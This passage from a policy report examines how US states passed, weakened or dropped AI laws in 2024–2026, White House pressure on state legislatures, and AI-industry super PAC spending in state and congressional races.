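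SB 5 has 39 sections on subjects ranging from children's social media to layoffs. It requires companies to give notice when they use an automated tool for hiring or firing, but Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it requires no risk assessments and does not address "algorithmic discrimination". It still encourages employers to test for bias, because they cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the software, and a court may consider whether they tested it.

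The law also borrows part of the frontier acts. Since October 1, 2026, frontier developers may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut left out safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so Connecticut protects more people on this point, although most accounts of frontier regulation omit its law.

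Texas narrowed its AI proposal before either chamber had voted. In December 2024, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709, which would have required reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk systems. After business and free-market groups attacked it, he replaced it in March 2025 with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June and which took effect on January 1, 2026. The new act forbids companies to build or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, incite self-harm or crime, or produce child sexual abuse material. Under the act, unequal results alone do not prove intent to discriminate. Polis had preferred this kind of rule for Colorado. It is almost useless to a rejected job applicant, because few companies set out to discriminate and those that do rarely leave proof.

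### Utah's two laws and the White House

In 2024 Utah became the first state to pass a law specifically on generative AI. The law, SB 149, required people in licensed occupations, such as health care, to disclose their use of it, and other businesses to disclose it when a customer asked. In 2025 legislators narrowed both duties, in what is the mildest reversal in the count and arguably a routine update. Licensed workers now have to disclose it only in high-risk exchanges, such as those involving medical or financial advice, and other businesses only when a customer asks clearly and unambiguously. But in the same session legislators also extended the law, which was about to expire in May 2025, to July 2027, and added separate rules for mental health chatbots.

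The 2026 bill, HB 286, did worse. Sponsored by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, it would have required large frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and would have protected whistleblowers. A House committee supported it unanimously, according to PYMNTS. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told legislators in a single sentence, in its memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill". The memo gave no legal reason. KUER (2026) reported that the bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked.

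The House majority leader then moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and would keep studying the subject. The cause is clearer than for most failed bills, because the bill had unanimous support in committee before the memo and its text had not become more controversial in the meantime.

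White House officials also intervened in Tennessee and Nebraska, where Republican senators had introduced bills modeled on the California and New York frontier laws. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee on April 7 that his bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning and now covered "only chatbots". The Nebraska bill was narrowed in the same way, but the evidence of White House involvement is a little weaker, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) relied on people familiar with the talks and the sponsor, Tanya Storer, did not comment. A person familiar with the matter described the contacts as part of broader conversations about the president's policy priorities.

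Florida's case is harder to attribute to White House pressure. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, backed an "AI Bill of Rights", which the state Senate passed in early March 2026. House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* mentions reported opposition from the administration, but nobody has published a document like the Utah memo. Perez and DeSantis had been fighting over other subjects for more than a year, so Perez may have welcomed a publicly acceptable reason to block the bill.

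An executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold some federal broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, which could cost Virginia more than $800 million of its nearly $1.5 billion allocation. Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, announced that AI bills could not conflict with the state's data protection law, impose unfunded costs or endanger the broadband money. Virginia's Democratic majority tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills, many of them carried over to 2027. The bills included rules on children's use of chatbots and on health insurers' use of AI to decide claims.

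Senator Saddam Salim, who sponsored the insurance bill, told Cardinal News (2026) that legislators were using the order as a "smoke screen" for excessive caution. Hayes himself partly supported this view when he told VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound. The chatbot bills also concerned child safety, which the White House had said it would not target, but Utah's bill had failed even though it included child protection too.

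By mid-June, ABC News had found no case of the federal government taking money from a state over an AI law, and the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for naming the "onerous" laws. Virginia therefore gave up a year of legislation over a threat that nobody had yet carried out. Youngkin, who vetoed HB 2094, had left office by then, but his Democratic successor, Abigail Spanberger, was also taking the broadband money into account, so the change of governor did not clear the way for AI rules.

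On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked President Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). DeSantis had already objected that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation (Daily Herald). He was right about the law, but the White House did not need preemption in Utah or Tennessee because a memo or a phone call to a friendly legislature was enough.

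### How Illinois passed its audit law

Illinois legislators had little to fear from the president, and several large AI companies supported them. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored SB 315, which *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) describes as part of a package of eight AI bills. By May 27, 2026, SB 315 had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to the news service Capitol News Illinois.

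OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI still preferred a federal law, but its representative told senators in April that aligned rules in Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel". Legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market. By using California's definitions, the bill spared developers the nuisance of another set and made the existing rules look more like a standard.

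The audit was the expensive addition, and it drew the main objection. TechNet, the industry group that had also criticized Colorado's act, warned that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This is a serious problem because financial auditors can rely on decades of accounting rules, while nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. California's new scheme for certifying verifiers may fill part of the gap before the Illinois audits start, although Illinois does not have to accept California's certificates.

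From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the state's AI safety act, explains any deviations and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which can include skipping the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one.

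The audit has a large gap. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who supports the audit and helped shape the bill, says in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release something dangerous. The auditor would confirm that the company had followed its framework. SB 1047 would have set a harder test, because its audits would have covered a developer's duty to take reasonable care.

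The Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws, and Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* described the vote as defying the administration's warning. Every House Republican who voted still supported the bill. Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, as he had said he would, and didn't demand changes, perhaps because legislators had already settled the disputes over dates and private lawsuits.

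Two older Illinois laws also remain in place. HB 3773, a 2024 amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, bars employers from using AI in a discriminatory way and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It took effect on schedule on January 1, 2026, while Colorado's AI act was still under debate. HB 1806, signed in August 2025, bars licensed therapists from handing therapy over to AI. Both laws impose short, specific duties on people the state already regulated.

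### Counting the cases

The table groups the measures by when the decisive change came. "Enacted" means the state signed the measure and had not weakened it by early December 2026.

| Measure | Subject | What happened | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed after the legislature passed it** | | | |
| California SB 1047 | Frontier models | Governor vetoed it, 2024 | Blocked |
| California AB 2286 | Driverless trucks | Governor vetoed it, 2024 | Blocked |
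| California SB 7 | Workplace decisions | Governor vetoed it, 2025 | Blocked |
| California AB 1064 | Children's chatbots | Governor vetoed it, 2025 | Blocked |
| Virginia HB 2094 | High-risk decisions | Governor vetoed it, 2025 | Blocked |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | Governor won a rewrite, 2025–26 | Weakened |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | High-risk decisions | Legislature delayed it, 2025, then replaced it, 2026 | Delayed, then repealed |
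| Utah SB 149 | AI disclosure | Legislature narrowed and extended it, 2025 | Weakened |
| **Changed or stopped before passage** | | | |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | High-risk decisions | No House vote after veto threat | Dropped |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | High-risk decisions, later disclosure | No House vote after veto threat | Narrowed, then dropped |
| Texas HB 1709, later HB 149 | High-risk decisions | Sponsor replaced it, 2025 | Narrowed, then enacted |
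| Utah HB 286 | Frontier models | No final House vote after White House memo, 2026 | Dropped |
| Florida AI Bill of Rights | Consumer and child protection | Speaker refused a vote, 2026 | Dropped |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Frontier models | Cut to chatbots, 2026 | Narrowed |
| Tennessee SB 2171 | Frontier models | Cut to chatbots, 2026 | Narrowed |
| Virginia's 2026 bills | Chatbots, insurance and others | Most killed or held until 2027 | Dropped or delayed |
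| **Became law and kept its terms** | | | |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | Signed 2025 | Enacted |
| California SB 947 | Workplace decisions | Signed 2026 | Enacted |
| California SB 1119 | Children's chatbots | Signed 2026 | Enacted |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Several | Signed 2026 | Enacted |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Workplace discrimination | Signed 2024 | Enacted |
| Illinois HB 1806 | AI in therapy | Signed 2025 | Enacted |
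| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | Signed 2026 | Enacted |

Eight of the 23 cases are strict reversals, in which the state undid or cut back something its legislature had passed. Five of these are vetoes, four of them by one governor. Another eight cases changed before passage, and White House pressure appears in five of those, all in 2026. Only Colorado's reversal involved direct federal action, and the state had decided to rewrite its act long before the Justice Department joined the lawsuit.

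A bill's subject seems to matter more to its fate than the state considering it. Five measures followed Colorado's original approach to high-risk decisions, one each in Colorado, Virginia and Texas and two in Connecticut, and none bound a company in its original form. Of seven frontier bills, one was vetoed, one was weakened, three stalled or were narrowed under White House pressure, and two, which rely mainly on disclosure, became law intact. A Colorado-style act could apply to any firm that screens applicants with software, while the main duties of a frontier law fall on a handful of very large companies, some of which asked for such a law.

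These numbers don't measure how often state AI rules fail, because the 23 measures are the ones that attracted attention, and a veto or a White House memo gets more attention than a modest law that takes effect on time. A representative sample of the hundreds of AI laws that states have enacted would probably include far more that survived intact, though many of those would only create study committees that nobody had a reason to oppose. The table also undercounts vetoes, since it includes none from Newsom's last round of decisions in September 2026.

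The totals also depend on what counts as one case. Virginia's 2026 bills share one row, and listing them separately would more than double the middle group. SB 53 counts as a success because Newsom signed it as passed, but someone tracking the ideas in SB 1047 would call it a partial defeat. Connecticut's SB 5 also counts as a success, though it omits nearly everything Maroney first asked for.

The last group may change the most over time. Only three of its seven laws were fully in force in early December 2026, and the oldest of those had been in force for about 16 months. Illinois legislators will hold a full session in 2027 before the state requires an audit from any developer, and Colorado's legislature used a similar interval to replace its act.

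## What has campaign money done to the state legislators who write AI rules?

Campaign money has so far had little visible effect on the legislators who write state AI rules. Investors and executives from the AI industry financed a campaign of about $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress in 2026. Bores lost to another supporter of the act. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won his race for Congress with help from technology donors. In state legislative races, most of the candidates Meta backed in Illinois lost, while most of those favored by technology companies and investors in California won. The main accounts of this spending identify no state legislator who changed a vote or a bill because of it, though some may have quietly decided not to write an AI bill.

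### How election money could change a state's rules

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its spending could change a state's AI rules by replacing the legislators who write them, deterring those who stay, or buying access to whoever wins.

The easiest effect to observe is replacement, in which a sponsor of AI rules loses to an opponent of them in a race close enough for advertising to matter. Deterrence is harder to detect, because a bill that a nervous legislator never introduces leaves no public record. The best evidence of deterrence would be a sponsor who dropped or softened a bill and explained why, or a fall in AI bills in the states where super PACs were most active.

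A donor who gives to a sure winner doesn't affect the election result but may gain access to the legislator, such as a meeting the following spring. Evidence that this access influences legislation would be amendments that follow a donor's requests, offered by legislators who took the donor's money. Even that would be ambiguous, since legislators also accept suggestions from companies that gave them nothing.

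### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that the network had raised more than $140 million by the spring of 2026. It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission.

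Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Only Congress could pass one, and most of the network's known spending has gone to congressional races. But in Florida the network sent $3 million to a state-level committee, and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that the network also funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor.

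Meta built its committees for state races. In September 2025 it launched the American Technology Excellence Project, promising to spend "tens of millions" of dollars on state candidates from both parties. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* lists the project's aims as defending American technology companies, promoting progress in AI, and putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. The company complained that legislators had introduced 1,100 state technology proposals that year. Meta's public statement on political activity names three more committees, which work in California, Illinois and Texas. The California one, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, received $20 million from Meta in its first summer. Totals for federal races therefore leave out these state committees.

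The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, opposes federal efforts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal protections. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. The nonprofit is tied to three super PACs: Public First PAC; Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First PAC.

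Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell who gave most of that $10 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit in the network on condition that none of the money go to elections. But a nonprofit that can pay for its other work with Anthropic's money has more of its remaining funds available for campaigns.

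Both of these networks support some guardrails, especially for children online, and differ most over whether a federal standard should displace state laws, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. OpenAI supported the Illinois audit law, SB 315, even while its president was financing Leading the Future. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, has funded one super PAC that supports strict AI rules and another that helps business-friendly Democrats in California.

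Opponents of state rules did not always spend more. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups that favor safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections by late June, compared with $22 million by groups such as Leading the Future. Leading the Future had raised more but was keeping much of it in reserve.

### Money in state legislative races

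In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, Meta's committee, Making Our Tomorrow, spent about $750,000 on four state legislative races, and one of its candidates won. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* names the winner as Paul Kendrick, who ran for a Chicago seat. The losers were Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and Jamie Andrade, a sitting representative. A super PAC financed by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel had also supported all three.

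Two months later the Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it. Meta's spending had not scared its members away from regulating AI. But the vote took little courage, because the primaries were over and two leading AI companies supported the bill.

California attracted far more money. Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on legislative races there in 2026, according to *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026). That article says the money helped elect nine Democrats, while another version of the story, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026), counts ten. Almost all the candidates the new super PACs favored won, many of them against more progressive Democrats.

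Political analysts told KQED for *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) that the super PACs mostly won by supporting Democrats in safely Democratic districts. This makes their record less impressive, but money could still decide which Democrat wins a safe seat. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party, so a moderate and a progressive Democrat can face each other in November.

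Many interests put money into the race for Assembly District 68, around Santa Ana. Greene (2026), in *Tech Billionaires Have Poured Historic Sums Into California Races*, reports that Grow California, a super PAC funded largely by Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars supporting David Penaloza. Another committee supporting Penaloza raised about $1.15 million. California's campaign finance regulator, FPPC (2026), lists only $100,000 of that as coming from California Leads, to which Meta and Google had each given $5 million. Most of the rest came from a California Chamber of Commerce committee and a coalition of insurance, energy, education and health care interests. A union-sponsored committee raised $2.46 million for Penaloza's rival, Jessie Lopez.

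The filings also show how hard it is to trace a company's influence. Penaloza's committee received $75,000 from the California Medical Association's election committee, whose top two donors were a medical group and Meta. A voter who looked up who paid for the advertisements could easily have thought the money came from doctors.

Technology donors also had reasons to spend that were largely unrelated to AI rules. Proposition 40, on California's November ballot, proposed a one-time tax on billionaires. A group whose top donors included the Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $158.5 million to the campaign against it, more than three times the reported $50 million spent on legislative seats. Larsen and his cryptocurrency company, Ripple Labs, gave another $10 million to oppose it. A legislator who sides with business on taxes may also do so on AI, but the $50 million does not measure how much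 the industry would pay to stop an AI bill.

Technology donors did badly in the race for governor, the office that has blocked the most AI bills. Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, received more money from the industry than any other candidate in the June primary. He conceded minutes after the polls closed, and with roughly 60 percent of ballots counted, he had about 4 percent of the vote.

In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia won his race for a state Senate seat in June, four months after the White House opposed his frontier AI bill. He made AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money a theme of his campaign and promised to keep working on AI in the Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. His win suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still be elected. It is weaker evidence that one can survive a well-funded attack, because Axios describes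 no large super PAC campaign against him.

### The race for New York's 12th district

Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, in October 2025, while companies were still lobbying over the text of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future made him its top target. An early advertisement from its side warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Public First and other groups then spent even more to support him. Of the $50.7 million that the two main networks spent on all congressional primaries, 42 percent went to supporting or opposing Bores.

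Published totals for the race range from just over $15 million to $27 million, mainly because they cover different groups and dates.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public | Not separated | Not separated | Over $15 million | Groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, before primary day |
| Sledge | Not separated | Not separated | $21.3 million | The two main networks, from federal records |
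| Stan | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | About $23 million | The two main networks |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | Leading the Future and all super PACs that favor safety rules |

The two sources that report spending for and against Bores separately agree that about $8 million was spent against him, but the amount spent supporting him is uncertain. Rogelberg's higher figure includes groups outside Public First, such as Larsen's You Can Push Back, which had spent nearly $2 million by the week before the primary. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Public First, roughly $2 million less than Stan reports. Stan may have included Larsen's money, but neither article explains the difference.

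By every final count, Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future by at least three to two. Bores still lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, with about 35 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39. Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. That was more than Leading the Future spent against Bores, so it is very hard to credit the AI industry with the result.

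The campaign did not replace a supporter of AI rules with an opponent. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", and he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores.

The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's group supports AI safety laws, so he had reason to credit the backlash. His account also leaves out the $13 million or more that Bores's allies spent, which could have raised Bores's profile without any backlash. When Axios asked about the result, Leading the Future co-founder Josh Vlasto talked about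 supporting candidates who want a national framework, rather than celebrating.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks were trying to influence other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to warn them against promoting AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted to show that it would protect those who did. If he is right, politicians received a mixed message, because a sponsor of AI rules could expect opponents to spend heavily and supporters to spend even more, but might still lose.

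### Other state legislators who ran for Congress

Wiener had much less trouble. He ran for the San Francisco seat of the retiring Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. The super PAC Abundant Future supported him with money from Larsen and Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In the June primary, he led Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor and fellow Democrat, by 41 percent to 29 with just over half the ballots counted. Pelosi endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026), but Chan conceded the day after the November election (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

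The legislator who wrote the country's most disputed state AI bill won a seat in Congress with help from technology investors. His donors may have cared more about his record on other subjects, such as housing, than about AI. Still, his victory shows that writing strict AI rules did not turn everyone in the industry against him. It also removes California's most experienced writer of AI bills from its Legislature, an outcome that Leading the Future might have welcomed but did not bring about.

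In Illinois, most of the money against state legislators came from the cryptocurrency industry. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, spent nearly $2.5 million against Representative La Shawn Ford, who had supported state rules for both AI and cryptocurrency. Fortune (2026) reported that Ford won his primary anyway, and he won the seat in November. Fairshake also spent more than $800,000 against State Senator Robert Peters, a supporter of cryptocurrency regulation. Peters finished third, far enough behind that the money probably did not decide the race.

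In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, a state representative who co-sponsored the 2024 AI Act, defeated the incumbent Republican congressman, Gabe Evans. Larsen's group You Can Push Back spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary, and Public First's network spent $600,000 against Evans. The act never took effect, but co-sponsoring it did not visibly hurt Rutinel and may have attracted some of this money.

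| Race in 2026 | Money from AI, technology or cryptocurrency donors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **State legislative seats** | | |
| Four Illinois primaries | About $750,000 from Meta's committee | One of its four candidates won |
| California Legislature | At least $50 million from technology companies and investors | Nine or ten favored Democrats won |
| **State legislators running for Congress** | | |
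| Alex Bores, New York | About $8 million against; $13 million to $19 million for | Lost to a RAISE Act co-sponsor |
| Scott Wiener, California | Support from a super PAC with technology donors | Won |
| La Shawn Ford, Illinois | Nearly $2.5 million against, from cryptocurrency | Won |
| Robert Peters, Illinois | Over $800,000 against, from cryptocurrency | Lost |
| Manny Rutinel, Colorado | $977,000 for; $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

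### The November results

Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology money in politics, calculated that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent $250 million on federal races in the 2026 midterms. The total excludes Meta's state committees and spending on California legislative races. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent $170 million of it. AI super PACs, including the groups that favor regulation, spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

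White's tracker, *Election results*, counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or as only leaning toward one party. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that, by the morning after the election, the side that cryptocurrency and AI money supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result. Across the twelve races, the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

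Those sums depend heavily on one race in Ohio, where the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and Brown won. Without that race, the spending on losers falls to about $11 million, well below the spending on winners. The nine losses in twelve races are therefore better evidence of poor results than the dollar totals.

In the competitive general election where it spent the most, Leading the Future backed the losing candidate. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats did well almost everywhere and took control of Congress. Most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, including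 some whom Public First had helped. Their defeats reflect the Democrats' strong year more than voters' views on state AI laws, although voters also sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

The super PACs described the results more favorably. Fairshake pointed to wins in 86 of the 93 races where it had spent money. White (2026) responded in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake is a cryptocurrency group, so its record is not direct evidence about AI money, but Leading the Future has followed a similar strategy. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated just before the election that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

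A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won without it. If it spends $50,000 supporting each of 70 certain winners, all of its candidates will win, but it won't have changed who sits in Congress. The spending may still buy access, because the winners know who supported them. White's analysis therefore weakens the claim that the money elects people, but doesn't show that it was wasted.

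Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, enough to finance two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

### Whether any legislator changed course

Axios, Rogelberg, Sledge and White covered AI campaign money, and none names a state legislator who changed a vote or dropped or softened a bill because of it. This is weak evidence that nobody did, since they were covering elections rather than legislative committees. Legislators in Tennessee and Utah spoke openly about pressure from the White House, but no comparable accounts have emerged about the super PACs. However, legislators have more reason to hide the influence of donors than that of a popular president.

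State legislatures also kept passing AI laws as campaign money accumulated. California's legislators passed several in the summer of 2026, when many of them were soon up for election. These laws show that legislators did not generally retreat from regulating AI, but the money may still have had smaller effects. A legislator worried about a super PAC might support a popular bill on children's chatbots and still avoid sponsoring strict rules for frontier developers.

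Even a losing campaign can deter state legislators, because those considering an AI bill will think about the months of hostile advertising that Bores faced as well as whether such campaigns usually succeed. Most would also have less help than he did. Public First's reported spending has gone mainly to congressional races, and Kovacevich doubted that the two networks would fight another race like the one in Manhattan. In Illinois, Meta spent an average of less than $200,000 per race, but many state legislative candidates could not easily match even that.

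Yet the 2026 results should have made the threat less frightening. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of it, a fear that Brown's victory reduced. Something similar may be true of AI money in the states. Bores nearly won, and Wiener, Ford, Rutinel and Fiefia did win. An ambitious legislator could reasonably conclude that writing AI rules attracts attention and sometimes donors.

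The evidence on access is more suggestive. In August 2025, Meta gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties. Major AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million that year to influence California politics, including lobbying, campaign contributions and gifts to causes lawmakers had chosen. Route Fifty (2026) reported that Google alone spent more than $3.5 million on technology-related lobbying. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told Greene that technology companies are "at the table for every negotiation in state politics", whichever candidates lose.

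Meta says that it does not expect anything in return for its campaign contributions, and that it supports state candidates who agree with its policy priorities. Both statements can be true, because a company that helps elect people who already agree with it does not need to ask them for favors. This also makes influence hard to prove. If a legislator Meta supported votes against an AI bill, the money may have changed the vote, or Meta may have supported the legislator because it expected that vote.

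More money is likely to reach state races. The advocacy group Build American AI has created a super PAC, Building the Future, to support and oppose state and federal candidates. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group's wider campaign, which began in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, would expand as legislatures developed bills for 2027.

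California will provide an earlier test when its new legislators vote on the shutdown, auditing and self-improvement bills now before them. Nine or ten of the Legislature's 120 members could decide a close vote. The Assembly passed SB 1047 in 2024 with 48 votes, and a bill normally needs 41. If eight of those supporters had not voted, the bill would have failed in the Assembly instead of being vetoed.

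## Is state AI policy less volatile than federal AI policy?

State AI laws have generally lasted longer than the federal government's main executive order on AI, partly because laws are harder to undo than orders. Neither level has passed enough AI statutes to show that one keeps them better than the other. The states' real advantage is that there are many of them, so one can keep a rule that another drops. A single act of Congress could remove much of that advantage. As of early December 2026, members of Congress had been trying to pass one for more than a year and a half without success.

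### What to measure

The simplest measure of volatility is the share of rules still in force after a set time, such as two years. By that measure, New York's RAISE Act counts as a success, although the governor's rewrite removed its strongest provision. A fair comparison therefore also has to account for how much of each rule survived, which requires judging which provisions mattered most.

The speed of a policy change also matters, because a company without time to prepare may waste a lot of money. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, while Colorado's politicians argued for two years before they replaced their AI act.

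It also matters whether rules fail together. If five states have similar rules and each depends on local politics, some will probably survive, but if one lobbying campaign or federal law can remove all five, they are not much safer than a single rule.

Policy can look stable only because legislators have passed few laws. Congress has never repealed a general law on frontier models because it has never passed one. A count of repeals would therefore make Congress look steady, even though federal policy toward frontier developers has changed direction twice since 2023.

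### Federal policy since 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share their safety test results. California and New York later wrote the same threshold into law.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than 15 months. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule to set up quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule. A finished rule would have stayed in effect for a while after the revocation, because an agency normally has to go through public notice and comment to repeal one.

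Some of Biden's policies survived in altered form. In April 2025, Trump's budget office replaced the Biden-era instructions on how federal agencies use AI, but it kept the agencies' chief AI officers and required risk checks for high-impact uses. That June, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and narrowed its mission.

The Commerce Department issued Biden's limits on exports of AI chips in January 2025 and announced on May 13 that it would withdraw them, two days before most companies had to comply. Companies spent time and legal fees on the limits, as they did on Colorado's 2024 act, but neither ever fully bound anyone.

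The second change of direction came under the same president. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates it to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Before then, Bullock writes, the administration had dismissed national security risks from AI and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

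On September 29, Trump and leading AI companies signed an accord on safety. On December 3, officials met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A Semafor report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) called the accord "nonbinding". A company that misses the December deadline will therefore not be breaking the law.

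Over about three years, the federal government required reports, dropped the requirement, and then turned to voluntary audits. An election explains why it dropped the requirement. New evidence about what models could do seems to explain much of the turn to audits, and may also explain why Newsom returned to audits and shutdown rules in the same months.

### The attempts to override state laws

While its own policy changed, the federal government kept trying to limit what states could do. The first serious attempt, a provision in a large budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. More than 30 California legislators from both parties objected to the provision in a letter, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible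 AI Innovation* (2025).

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze on July 1, 2025, but opposition was less complete than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had led the push for the freeze, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. The freeze's supporters still wanted it.

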